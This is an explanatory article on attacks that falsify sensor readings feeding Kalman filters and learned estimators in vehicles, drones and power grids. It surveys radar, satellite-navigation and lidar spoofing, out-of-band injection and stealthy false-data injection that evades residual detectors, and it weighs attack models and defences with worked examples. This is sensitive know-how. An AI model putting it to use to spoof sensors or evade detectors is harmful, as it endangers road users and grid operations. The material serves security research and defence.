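# Attacks on sensor data that feed machine-learning estimators in cyber-physical systems

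## From sensor readings to an estimate

Many machines act on quantities that no single instrument measures. A driverless car needs the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, and a grid operator needs voltages at points that have no meter. In both cases, a computer combines readings from many sensors, each slightly wrong, into an estimate. Someone who falsifies a few of those readings can shift the estimate, so that the car brakes or the grid switches based on a false estimate. The algorithm that combines the readings used to rely on equations alone, but engineers now often train part or all of it on data. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, argue that counteracting attacks on sensor data "has not seen sufficient study".

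Cars and grids of this sort are cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and act on a physical process. The computational and physical parts together determine how such a system behaves, according to *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another NIST entry, *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists traffic management, health care, manufacturing and energy supply among the uses.

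Fang and colleagues use a connected-vehicle network as an example. Cars and roadside equipment share sensor data, which the network uses to locate objects for navigation and collision avoidance. Suppose that 50 sensors in this network report, once a second, how far one car has travelled along a road. The state is the set of physical quantities to be estimated, here the car's position and velocity. A reading is one sensor's reported measurement at one time step. The estimator is the algorithm that turns readings into an estimate of the state, and it is a learned estimator if engineers have fitted any part of it to data.

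### The model behind the estimate

Nearly all the work on this problem starts from two equations, which engineers call a state-space model:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + w

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v

Here x(t) is the state at time step t and y(t) is the reading. The function f describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and h gives the reading a perfect sensor would produce. For a car moving at 20 metres per second, f adds 20 metres to the position each second and leaves the velocity unchanged, while h picks out the position. No sensor in this example measures velocity, so the estimator has to infer it from how successive positions change.

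The term w is process noise, which covers whatever f leaves out, such as gusts of wind or the driver's foot on the pedal. The term v is measurement noise, the sensor's random error. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* that both terms must also absorb any mismatch between the equations and the real system. For convenience, classical theory assumes that both terms average to zero, that they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of known spread, and that the error at one step carries no information about the error at the next.

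Fusion combines the readings of many sensors at a central point. Fang and colleagues use maximum-likelihood fusion, which chooses the position that would make the observed readings most probable. If every sensor has independent Gaussian noise of the same spread, this position is the plain average of the readings. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sensors. In their simulations of vehicle paths, the normalised error was 5.03 × 10⁻⁵ with ten sensors and 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ with 50, which matches the expected ratio of about √5. This fusion rule involves no learning, but they found that highly optimised learned fusion performs about as well.

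### One step of a Kalman filter

An average of the current readings ignores everything the network knew a second ago. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman developed in the late 1950s and which the Apollo programme used in an extended form to track its spacecraft, brings that knowledge in. At each time step it predicts the new state from the old estimate, predicts the reading that should follow, and then corrects the predicted state according to how far the actual reading differs. That difference, y(t) − h(predicted state), is the residual; much of the literature calls it the innovation. The correction is

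new estimate = predicted state + K × residual

where K, the Kalman gain, sets how much of the residual to believe.

In a simple example with one sensor that ignores velocity, the filter predicts that the car is at 100 metres. The sensor reads 102 metres, so the residual is 2 metres. With a gain of 0.25, the filter moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 100.5 metres. If an attacker replaces the reading with 140 metres, the residual becomes 40 metres, and the filter adds a quarter of that to its prediction, giving an estimate of 110 metres.

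In this one-dimensional case, the gain of 0.25 comes from the formula K = P / (P + R), where P is the variance (squared spread) of the error in the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement noise. If P is 1 and R is 3, the gain is 1/4. With these values, residuals should have a standard deviation of √(1 + 3) = 2 metres, so a reading of 102 is ordinary and a reading of 140 is twenty standard deviations out. But K does not depend on the reading, so the filter gives 140 the same weight as 102 unless engineers add a separate test on the size of the residual.

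The error also outlasts the false reading, because the next prediction starts from 110. If the gain stays at 0.25 and every later reading is genuine, the 9.5-metre gap between the two estimates shrinks by a quarter at each step and is still about 2.3 metres after five steps. If the attacker keeps adding the same false offset, the error grows towards the full offset.

When the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian with known spread, no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter. The filter also gives the uncertainty of its estimate (in the example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.75 after the correction), and the amount of computation per step does not grow with time. When f or h is nonlinear, engineers commonly use the extended Kalman filter, which replaces each function with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. Majewski and Żugaj (2026),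 in *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation*, call it the industry standard for drones. The unscented Kalman filter instead passes a small set of sample points through the functions themselves.

### Why engineers train estimators instead

The assumptions often fail. A rule that a car keeps its velocity from one second to the next only roughly approximates driving, and for some sensors, such as motor current used to estimate speed, nobody can write h down exactly. Noise is a worse problem. In *Recursive KalmanNet*, Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) at the navigation firm Exail note that errors in satellite positioning are rarely independent or Gaussian, because the same atmospheric conditions persist from one reading to the next and signal quality changes between town and country. On a drone, rotor vibration and hard manoeuvres alter the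 noise in mid-flight. An extended Kalman filter can also be slower than a compact trained network, because it must recompute its approximations and invert a matrix at every step.

The most direct remedy is to replace the equations with a neural network that maps the readings straight to the state. Engineers collect many recorded trajectories, each pairing a sequence of readings with the true states, and adjust the network's parameters until its mean squared error on them is small. The network is usually recurrent, which means it carries an internal memory from step to step and can use past readings as well as the present one. This approach needs no f, h or noise figures, but it needs a great deal of labelled data. Shlezinger and colleagues note that engineers cannot easily explain the network's output, that it usually supplies no measure of its own uncertainty, and that it may need retraining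 if the system changes.

A physics-informed network keeps the equations as a restraint on training. The training score has two parts:

loss = error on the data + λ × violation of the physical equations

Suppose the network estimates that a car covers 30 metres in one second at a speed of 20 metres per second. The second term penalises this inconsistency, with weight λ. In the versions that Shlezinger and colleagues review, the network replaces f, and a Kalman-type filter then uses it together with a known h. The penalty is computed only during training, so it shapes the network's parameters but does not check each new estimate in service. A related design adds a trained correction to a physical f and limits the correction's size, so that training data cannot move the model far from the physics.

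KalmanNet, which Guy Revach and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps most of the Kalman filter. It predicts the state and the reading with approximate versions of f and h, computes the residual, and applies the same correction as before. But a recurrent network computes the gain K, so nobody has to specify the noise. The network receives four inputs: the change from the previous reading, the residual, the change between the last two estimates, and the size of the last correction. Its memory replaces P and R in the gain formula. There is no true gain to use as a training target, so engineers train the network on the accuracy of the final estimate.

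In the worked example, the gain was 0.25 whether the reading was 102 or 140. In KalmanNet, the gain depends partly on the reading. A residual of 40 might produce a small gain, which would limit the harm, or a large one, and if no such residual occurred in training, the network has not been trained to produce either.

Shlezinger and colleagues compared several designs on a simulated particle following a chaotic path in three dimensions. They gave the filters a coarser time step than the simulation used, so every f was somewhat wrong. The extended Kalman filter had a mean squared error of −6.3 decibels and KalmanNet had −11.1 (lower is better), so KalmanNet's error was about a third as large. DANSE, which learns from readings without the true states, had −10.1. The comparison did not include a physics-informed network or a network that maps readings straight to the state.

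### Where learned estimators stand in 2026

Much of the work since then repairs weaknesses of KalmanNet. The original design doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so Mortada and colleagues added a second recurrent network to do so. They tested their filter on a simulated object moving in a line, with noise that switched at random between two levels. Accuracy improved modestly. In one of the noisier settings, their filter had an error of −5.1 decibels, compared with −3.9 for a Kalman filter that assumed a single fixed noise level and −6.9 for a filter that knew the true noise level at every step. In the least noisy setting, it did no better than the fixed filter.

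Tests on recorded data are more informative, and the early ones went badly. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), by Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, reports that the original KalmanNet was less accurate than conventional filters on real automotive radar data and tracked unstably. Their version gives radar, lidar (ranging by laser) and camera each a separate part of the network, because the sensors err differently. Radar measures distance well and sideways position poorly, and a camera does the reverse. On nuScenes, a set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, the new version's mean error along the direction of travel was 2.13 metres, against 4.35 for an unscented Kalman filter. The median error was 0.26 metres for both, so the typical estimate was no better and the whole advantage came from fewer or smaller large mistakes. The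 conventional filters had also not been intensively tuned for these data.

Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, keep the analytical gain and let a network adjust it only within fixed bounds. Their design had 26.4 to 49.7 per cent less error than a plain unscented filter in three simulated systems. Over 11 recorded drone flights, each held out of training in turn, it cut position error by 22.4 per cent and velocity error by 34.3 per cent. Majewski and Żugaj restrict the network further, training it only to decide how fast the filter should revise its noise estimates. They argue that letting a network set the gain loses the classical filter's stability guarantees. In their tests, purely data-driven filters diverged when the dynamics differed from those in training.

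Other researchers instead learn more of the filter from data. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) trains the prediction as well as the gain, for systems where f is unknown, and *IMMNet* (2026) adapts KalmanNet to targets that manoeuvre.

Shlezinger and colleagues mention uses in brain–machine interfaces, echo cancellation, financial monitoring, wireless beam tracking and monitoring by drone. Mehrfard and colleagues describe data-driven methods as established in both industry and research on driver assistance. Often the learned component comes before the filter. In their nuScenes tests, a separate trained network turned camera images into object positions, which the filter then treated as readings. By contrast, the evidence for a learned gain in vehicles and drones comes from simulations and recordings, and most such designs still have to displace the extended Kalman filter.

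### The assumption they share

These estimators all treat a reading as the truth, as the sensor would measure it, plus noise. A learned estimator also needs the noise in service to resemble the noise in its training data. Ko and Shafieezadeh explicitly take h to be correct throughout and attribute anything odd about the readings to v, a random term that averages to zero. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, observe that KalmanNet tolerates moderate changes but remains specialised to its training conditions. They add a second network that monitors the residuals and triggers retraining during operation when the filter seems to be failing. This method allows for drift in the noise or dynamics, but it still treats the readings as evidence about the physical system.

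A sensor attack adds a term that none of these models contains:

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v + a

The attacker chooses a, which need not average to zero, be independent from one sensor to the next, or resemble anything in the training data. Fusion offers much less protection against an attack than against noise. The random errors of 50 sensors largely cancel, but if ten of the 50 report the car 40 metres too far along the road, the plain average shifts by 8 metres for as long as the attack lasts. Adding attacked examples to the training data would help only against attacks like those examples. Fang and colleagues train only on unattacked data because collecting data that represent every attack seems impossible to them.

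## How false readings get into the system

A reading starts as a physical signal, such as a radio echo or a pulse of light. A transducer turns the signal into a voltage, which circuits amplify, filter and digitise. A wire or radio link then carries the resulting number to the estimator. An attacker can interfere at each of these points. Every attack appears as the extra term a in the measurement equation, but the attacker's control over a varies widely. At the lowest level, denial, the estimator gets no usable reading. With a bias, the attacker shifts the reading by an amount they control only roughly. With free choice of value, the attacker sets the exact number the estimator receives. Fang and colleagues assume free choice in their attack model and argue that many known attacks provide it. Some do, but most published attacks give the attacker less control.

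### Delaying a radar echo

An in-band attack uses the kind of signal that the sensor exists to measure. If it makes the sensor report a plausible but false value, it is a case of spoofing. Radar offers the simplest example. A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after θ seconds, the object is at distance

d = cθ / 2

where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. In the example that Fang and colleagues give, an attacker receives the pulse, stores it in a digital memory and plays it back with an extra delay τ. The radar then reports

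c(θ + τ) / 2 = d + cτ / 2

so the distance is wrong by cτ/2, whatever the true distance. A delay of 0.27 microseconds produces an error of 40 metres. Since the attacker picks τ, Fang and colleagues conclude that the attacker has complete control over the reported distance.

Car radars are harder to spoof. A replayed pulse always arrives late, so simple replay cannot make an object appear closer than the attacker. To do that, the attacker must predict the next pulse and answer it early. These radars also measure speed separately from distance, by comparing the phase of successive echoes, so a simple check can expose a fake object whose distance shrinks while its measured speed stays at zero. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) describes a single rogue radar, designed to ride in the car ahead, that controls both measurements together. When it faked an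 emergency stop, the reported distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds and the reported speed changed to match. However, this was a laboratory bench test in which 15-metre cables connected two stationary radios and the attacker knew the victim radar's settings.

*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, a 2022 paper, reports the first spoofing attack on a radar in an unrestricted real-world setting. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, explain that such attacks are difficult because the attacker must estimate the radar's sweep, timing and frequency very accurately while the vehicles move and the clocks on both sides drift. Their method for doing this worked in simulation. A later system, MadRadar, estimates an unknown radar's parameters in real time and can then add, remove or move objects in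 its readings, according to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025). An attacker can therefore choose what false values a radar reports, as long as the attacker can stay synchronised with it.

### Satellite navigation and lidar

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time into a distance. With at least four satellites, it can solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error. Most civilian signals have a public format and no encryption, so an attacker can choose a false position, calculate the signals a receiver would pick up there, and transmit them.

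*Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (European Space Agency, 2026) distinguishes spoofing from jamming and meaconing. Jamming drowns out the real signals without supplying false ones. Meaconing rebroadcasts genuine signals from somewhere else, so on its own it can only make the receiver report the place where they were recorded. Full spoofing lets an attacker choose the false reading almost freely. However, *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on autonomous vehicles, finds that noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver often limit the precision of spoofing to a matter of metres.

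A lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to build a cloud of points. An attacker can fire pulses that resemble reflections to create a ghost vehicle or overwrite a real vehicle's points. The attacker has less precise control than with radar. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the attacker can reach only part of the field of view and inject only a limited number of points, and newer lidars randomise their timing or give each pulse a fingerprint. Creating an object within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult.

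Vehicles also find their own position by matching lidar scans against a map, and attacking this process requires less precision. In tests on real ground vehicles, the *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in all three popular localisation algorithms it targeted. Such attacks often fail in places full of distinctive features, such as city streets. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame this by changing the injected pattern over time. They also detected the attack by comparing the lidar position with one computed from the vehicle's own motion sensors. Both papers measure success by how far the estimate drifts, so they show that an attacker can cause a large error, but not that the attacker can choose the position freely.

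Some in-band attacks need no transmitter. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors redirect a lidar's own beams, so that false objects appear in its data or real ones vanish. The lidar times every reflection correctly, but the assumed direction of travel is wrong. In the experiments, mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and triggered hazardous manoeuvres.

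A false reading from one sensor can also corrupt another sensor's data. Many vehicles use satellite navigation to correct lidar scans for the vehicle's motion during the scan, so a false position can distort the point cloud. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the published version of this attack is feasible, because the attacker would need the victim's lidar data.

### Signals that a sensor should ignore

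An out-of-band attack uses a signal that the sensor should not respond to. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) gives the example of using radio waves to alter what a microphone records. It classes holding a flame to a thermometer as in-band, since the thermometer correctly measures a real temperature.

Attackers can use a practically endless range of signals, so *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the February 2026 NDSS security conference, classifies attacks by the physics involved. It sorts signals into seven kinds: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. A seven-by-seven table has one cell for each conversion of energy from one kind to another. A sensor is vulnerable if some path through the table starts at a signal the attacker can send and ends in the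 electrical column, because the sensor digitises electrical signals. In one known attack, the attacker shines a laser at a microphone. The light heats the microphone's parts, the heat moves its membrane, and the movement produces a voltage, as it does when someone speaks.

Xiao and colleagues divide the weaknesses into two types. In an out-of-range weakness, the signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or outside the intended frequencies, such as ultrasound on a microphone or light so bright that a camera's output sticks at its maximum. In a cross-field weakness, the signal is of the wrong physical kind, as when sound moves a motion sensor.

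An attacker can use sound to falsify an accelerometer's readings. The accelerometers in phones, drones and cars contain a microscopic mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the sensor turns its displacement into a voltage. The mass has a resonant frequency, at which small pushes build up into a large swing. Sound at that frequency shakes the mass, and the voltage oscillates although the device is not accelerating.

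This oscillation is fast and averages to zero, so the circuits should remove it. Several flaws can let it through. Filters weaken unwanted frequencies but do not block strong ones completely. An amplifier that receives too large a signal clips the peaks, and if it clips one side more than the other, the average is no longer zero and the reading gains a constant offset. The digitiser adds a third problem, aliasing. A signal of frequency f, sampled at rate s, appears in the data at frequency

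|f − k × s|

where k is the whole number nearest to f/s. Suppose that a sensor takes 100 samples a second. A vibration of 101 cycles per second then looks like a slow sway of one cycle per second, and a vibration of exactly 100 looks like a constant acceleration. An estimator that integrates a constant false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared will be wrong by 5 metres after ten seconds.

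Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks by range, cost, equipment size and how much the attacker had to know about the sensor. The table gives some of their findings on range and required knowledge.

| Attack | Demonstrated range | Knowledge of the sensor | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound on motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Resonant frequency | Denial or false values |
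| Bright laser on optical sensors | More than 10 m | None | Denial |
| Radio interference with sensors and their wiring | Often 0.1 m or less | Sensitive frequencies | Denial or false values |
| Interference along a power cable | More than 10 m in several cases | Sensitive frequencies | Denial or false values |

The cheapest laser equipment cost under 100 dollars, but keeping the beam on a distant sensor usually requires a fixed mount. Radio attacks often required bulky laboratory equipment worth more than 10,000 dollars. Acoustic attacks on motion sensors typically needed an audio amplifier, which makes them harder to carry out discreetly.

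Even these figures may overstate what an attacker can do. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to adopt threat models that make attacks more likely to succeed, which can exaggerate the practical danger. Their ratings for prior knowledge also cover only the sensor, but an attacker who wants a particular outcome must understand the rest of the system too. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen observed in 2019 that all openly published out-of-band attacks had taken place in laboratories. Zhang and colleagues add that background noise, shielding and sensor mounting make acoustic and electromagnetic attacks unreliable. The figure of 7.7 metres is the reach of the best published attack, and a moving vehicle would be a much harder target.

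Attackers also have limited control over the value the sensor outputs. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) models in-band attacks by treating the sensor's output voltage as proportional to the sum of the genuine and injected signals. Out-of-band signals also tend to add to the genuine output or distort it. To produce a chosen value, the attacker must therefore either know the genuine signal or overwhelm it, and must also account for how the circuits change the injected signal. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen distinguish coarse attacks, which only disrupt a measurement, from precise ones, which inject a chosen waveform. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose the value freely, which is reasonable as a worst case but does not describe the typical out-of-band attack.

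### Falsification in transit

Once a sensor has digitised its reading, an attacker on the link to the estimator can replace the number with any value, without having to aim a beam or match a resonance. Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite wireless attacks on unprotected links that falsified car tyre pressures, altered insulin doses and changed pacemaker settings.

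An attacker can do harm by falsifying a data feed that seems peripheral. In some designs, connected vehicles select their radio frequency according to rainfall, because rain weakens some frequencies more than others. Bello, Aiyewunmi and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection in V2X*, simulated an attacker who dictated a vehicle's frequency, and therefore its communication range, by falsifying only the rainfall figure.

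Cryptography largely solves tampering on the link. In message authentication, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from each message, and the receiver uses the key to check the tag. If someone without the key alters the message, the check will almost certainly fail. A valid tag therefore shows that the message came from a holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid authentication tag does not prove that the reading is true. If a delayed echo causes a radar to report 140 metres instead of 100, the radar will compute a valid tag for 140 metres. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen say more generally that there is no way to authenticate a measurement or the analogue connection between a sensor and the processor. Putting both on one chip with an encrypted output does not help, and acoustic attacks have worked against gyroscopes built that way.

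Satellite navigation is a partial exception, because the signal that the receiver measures is itself a message from a known sender. Galileo, the European Union's system, has authenticated its navigation messages for civilian users since 24 July 2025, under a service with the acronym OSNMA. Billions of receivers cannot share a secret key, so the satellites send each message with a tag and publish the key later. The keys form a chain in which

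K(i) = Hash(K(i+1))

where Hash is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The satellites release the keys in ascending order, starting from K(0), which carries a digital signature. A receiver can check that a new key belongs to the chain by hashing it back to an earlier one, but nobody can work out the next key in advance. A forger has to wait for the key, and by then the message is out of date.

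This scheme has two gaps. One is that the tag covers the message's contents, including the satellite's orbit and clock data, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute distance. An attacker can therefore keep the genuine message and change its timing, and the receiver will still accept the tag (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*).

The second gap is the receiver's own clock. To reject old messages, the receiver compares the time in the signal with its own time and continues only if the two roughly agree. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes attacks that falsify both times. Many receivers take their time from a network without authentication, so an attacker can set the clock back and then transmit signals that match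 the false time. The researchers tested this on two commercial receivers and two software-based ones. All their attacks passed authentication, and the receivers reported places and times the researchers had chosen, although the times had to be in the past. The attacker needs access to the time source and a transmitter near the victim that is strong enough to suppress the real signals.

A second Galileo service should close the first gap. According to *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, from Galileo's service centre (GSC), it will authenticate the ranging signal itself. The satellites transmit an unpredictable encrypted code. The receiver records a brief sample, waits for the OSNMA key, and uses it to decrypt a reference copy of the code. It then checks that the sample matches this copy at the expected delay.

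On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the new signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports the result and gives 2027 as the date for the service's formal validation. ESA expects the two services together to defeat a wide range of spoofing attacks. Interference with satellite navigation already happens daily in many regions, especially near conflict zones.

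Neither service can keep interference from blocking a signal. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports Finnish research in which strong jamming overcame OSNMA. An attacker who can no longer control the position a receiver calculates may still be able to stop it from calculating one. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rules out safety-critical use of OSNMA unless certified systems complement it.

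### From a false reading to a false estimate

A false reading does not always do damage. Xiao and colleagues examine three features of modern cyber-physical systems that change its effect, and each can help either the attacker or the defender.

In closed-loop control, a system measures the result of its own actions and corrects any error. Such systems tolerate a good deal of noise. Flight controllers, for instance, are immune to most of the oscillations faster than five cycles per second that sound induces in a gyroscope. The controller can also predict roughly what its sensors should report next, so a large residual (the difference between the prediction and the reading) is a warning. But false readings can make the system correct errors that don't exist. A camera stabiliser that receives false motion readings, for example, will shake the camera to compensate. The danger is greatest with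 sensors that measure a rate of change, because the errors accumulate. If a gyroscope reports one degree per second too much, the heading computed from it is wrong by 60 degrees after a minute.

AI perception, such as a neural network that finds vehicles in lidar data, makes crude attacks less effective. The link between raw data and output is so complicated that an attacker who adds arbitrary noise will rarely get the output they want. But an attacker who studies the network can optimise the injected signal, and researchers have used this approach to find small patterns that cause large errors. Even an attacker with poor physical control, who can add only a few lidar points, may still make the network detect a vehicle that isn't there by adding the points to which it is most sensitive.

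Later stages of the software can magnify the error. Zhang and colleagues describe how a moving ghost vehicle at medium range, where lidar spoofing is feasible, could still cause an emergency stop. The tracking software follows the ghost, the prediction software extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is the most obvious protection. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect them. Attacking several sensors at once is difficult even when they measure the same thing, because different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies. Interference along a shared power cable is an exception, since it can reach every sensor on the cable.

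However, fusion does not weight its sensors equally, and the weights change from moment to moment. The Kalman gain, K = P / (P + R), rises with P, the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose a car predicts its position from lidar and motion sensors and corrects the prediction with satellite navigation. With the same values as before (P = 1, R = 3), a false offset of 40 metres moves the estimate by 10 metres. On a stretch of road with few landmarks, lidar might locate the car poorly and P might rise to 27. The gain would then be 0.9, and the same offset would move the estimate by 36 metres. While P stays this high, an attacker who controls the satellite navigation readings largely controls the estimate.

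Both surveys discuss work by Shen and colleagues, who exploited this effect in a driving system that fused satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. They spoofed the navigation signal, waited for moments when the other sensors were uncertain, and caused enough drift to take the vehicle off the road. Nashimoto and colleagues found a similar weakness in devices that estimate orientation from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. False readings from one of the three sensors could change the fused result.

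Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation. Only four had been tried on a system with sensor fusion, so the evidence for the other 55 does not show how they would affect an estimate that a vehicle computes from several sensors.

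## What the attacker is assumed to know and control

Whether a defence works depends on what its designers let the attacker do. A method that reliably removes three false readings out of 50 may fail when there are ten. Researchers therefore start from an attack model, which they usually write as the measurement equation with one extra term for each sensor:

y_i(t) = h_i(x(t)) + v_i(t) + a_i(t)

The index i numbers the sensors, and a_i(t) is zero for every sensor outside the attacked set. *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021) uses this form. The form also covers replacing a reading entirely, in which case a_i(t) is the false value minus the genuine one.

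### Four choices

The equation does not specify how many sensors the attacker controls, how much they can change each reading, what they know, or whether the attack must stay hidden.

The most common restriction on the number of sensors, called sparsity, is that the attacker controls at most k of them and the defender knows k. Some threat models place no limit on how much the attacker can change a reading, while others limit each change to a small amount, as research on fooling image classifiers usually does.

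Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, distinguish what the attacker knows about the system (its equations, detector and alarm threshold), which data channels the attacker can read, and which the attacker can alter. For example, someone who spoofs a radar may alter one reading without seeing any of the others, while an eavesdropper may have read-only access to every channel.

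Missing even one fact about the estimator can make an attack less precise. In *Strategies to Design Signals to Spoof Kalman Filter*, Zhang, Zhou and Tokekar (2017) looked for the smallest false offsets that would push a Kalman filter's estimate a chosen distance off course. Because the Kalman gain does not depend on the readings, an attacker who knew the filter's starting estimate and uncertainty could work out the whole sequence of offsets in advance and achieve that distance exactly. An attacker who had to guess the starting point achieved it only on average.

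A detector typically computes a score from the residuals and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Anand and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the score never passes the threshold.

A stealthy attack need not be small. Take the filter from the earlier example, with a gain of 0.25 and ordinary residuals of about 2 metres, and suppose that it raises an alarm at 6 metres. A sudden offset of 40 metres sets off the alarm. But suppose the attacker keeps each false reading just 1 metre beyond the error already present in the prediction. The estimate then moves a further 0.25 metres at every step and is 40 metres out after 160 steps, while the chance of an alarm at any one step rises only from about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. (A detector that added up residuals over many steps would have a better chance of noticing the steady excess.)

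Khazraei and colleagues argue that the usual analysis of small, bounded changes is wrong for systems with a memory, because an effective stealthy attack on such a system has to evolve with it, and the offset may grow without limit. They cite a result that, for a linear system with a Kalman filter, the error can become arbitrarily large if and only if some deviation of the system does not die out by itself and the attacker controls every sensor that would register it.

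### The model of Fang and colleagues

Besides the free choice of value already described, Fang and colleagues let the attacker change the attack, the set of attacked sensors and the size of that set at every time step. The defender does not know which sensors are more likely to be attacked, and cannot assume that the number of attacked sensors is limited or that the attacks follow any pattern over time.

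Some work considers both attackers who know the details of the defence and attackers who do not. Those who know the details place false readings as far from the truth as the defence will accept. Neither kind of attacker has to stay hidden.

The model still assumes that at least one sensor remains uncompromised and that the attacker cannot alter the training data. The experiments are narrower than the model because they keep the number of attacked sensors fixed throughout each run.

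A detector can fail when its assumptions about the attacker are wrong. Fang and colleagues tested a detector designed for sparse attacks by adding a large constant to the readings of some of their 50 simulated sensors. The normalised error was 31 with ten sensors attacked, 92 with 30 and 122 with 40. Their own method's error was less than 0.0001. The detector's error rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of sensors attacked, which suggests that it removed hardly any of the false readings. They acknowledge that it performs well on the sparse attacks it was designed for.

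The table compares their model with four others.

| Attack model | What the attacker can change | What the attacker usually knows | Route that makes it realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Any value on any sensors, with a new choice at every step | Either nothing about the defence or all its details | Tampering at a point where many sensors' readings meet |
| Sparse | Any value on at most k sensors | Often the full system | Spoofing one or two sensors, each with its own transmitter |
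| Small and bounded | Many inputs, each by a limited amount | The trained network, or a copy of it | A pattern in front of a camera, or a few false lidar points |
| Stealthy | Only values that keep the detector quiet | Equations, detector and threshold | Tampering with meters or with an unauthenticated link |
| Training data | Recorded readings, before the estimator enters service | What the data will train | Access to stored data, or a sensor attack while engineers collect it |

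Spoofing and out-of-band attacks usually reach one sensor at a time. Falsifying 40 of 50 sensors on different vehicles would therefore take many transmitters, whereas an intruder in the network that gathers the readings could do it without any if the messages were unauthenticated or the intruder held the keys. The model of Fang and colleagues fits that intruder much better than it fits a roadside attacker with a radio.

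Sensor data and training data are also less separate than they appear in the table. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a controller still learning about its system while in service would also learn from the attacker's false readings. The self-adapting version of KalmanNet, which retrains during operation, would have the same problem.

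### An injection that leaves the residual unchanged

Power grids provide the best-known example of a stealthy attack. The state here is the voltage angle at each bus (a junction where lines meet), and meters report power flows. Engineers often use a linear approximation called the DC model:

y = Hx + v

The matrix H has one row for each meter and one column for each state variable, and its entries depend on the grid's layout and the impedance of its lines. The control centre chooses the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings:

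x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWy

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then compares the size of the residual, y − Hx̂, with a threshold. Engineers had refined this test for decades, and some versions could handle several bad readings that were correlated with one another.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that every version had the same hole. Let c be any error that the attacker wants in the estimate, and let the attacker add a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then changes by

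(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = c

which is exactly the error the attacker wanted. The new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the genuine readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

For example, suppose three meters read x1, x2 and x1 − x2, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). To add 1 to the estimate of x1 without changing the estimate of x2, the attacker chooses c = (1, 0), which gives a = (1, 0, 1). The table uses one set of slightly noisy readings and weights each meter equally.

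| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate of (x1, x2) | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 | (5.1, 2.9) | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| With a = (1, 0, 1) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | (6.1, 2.9) | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
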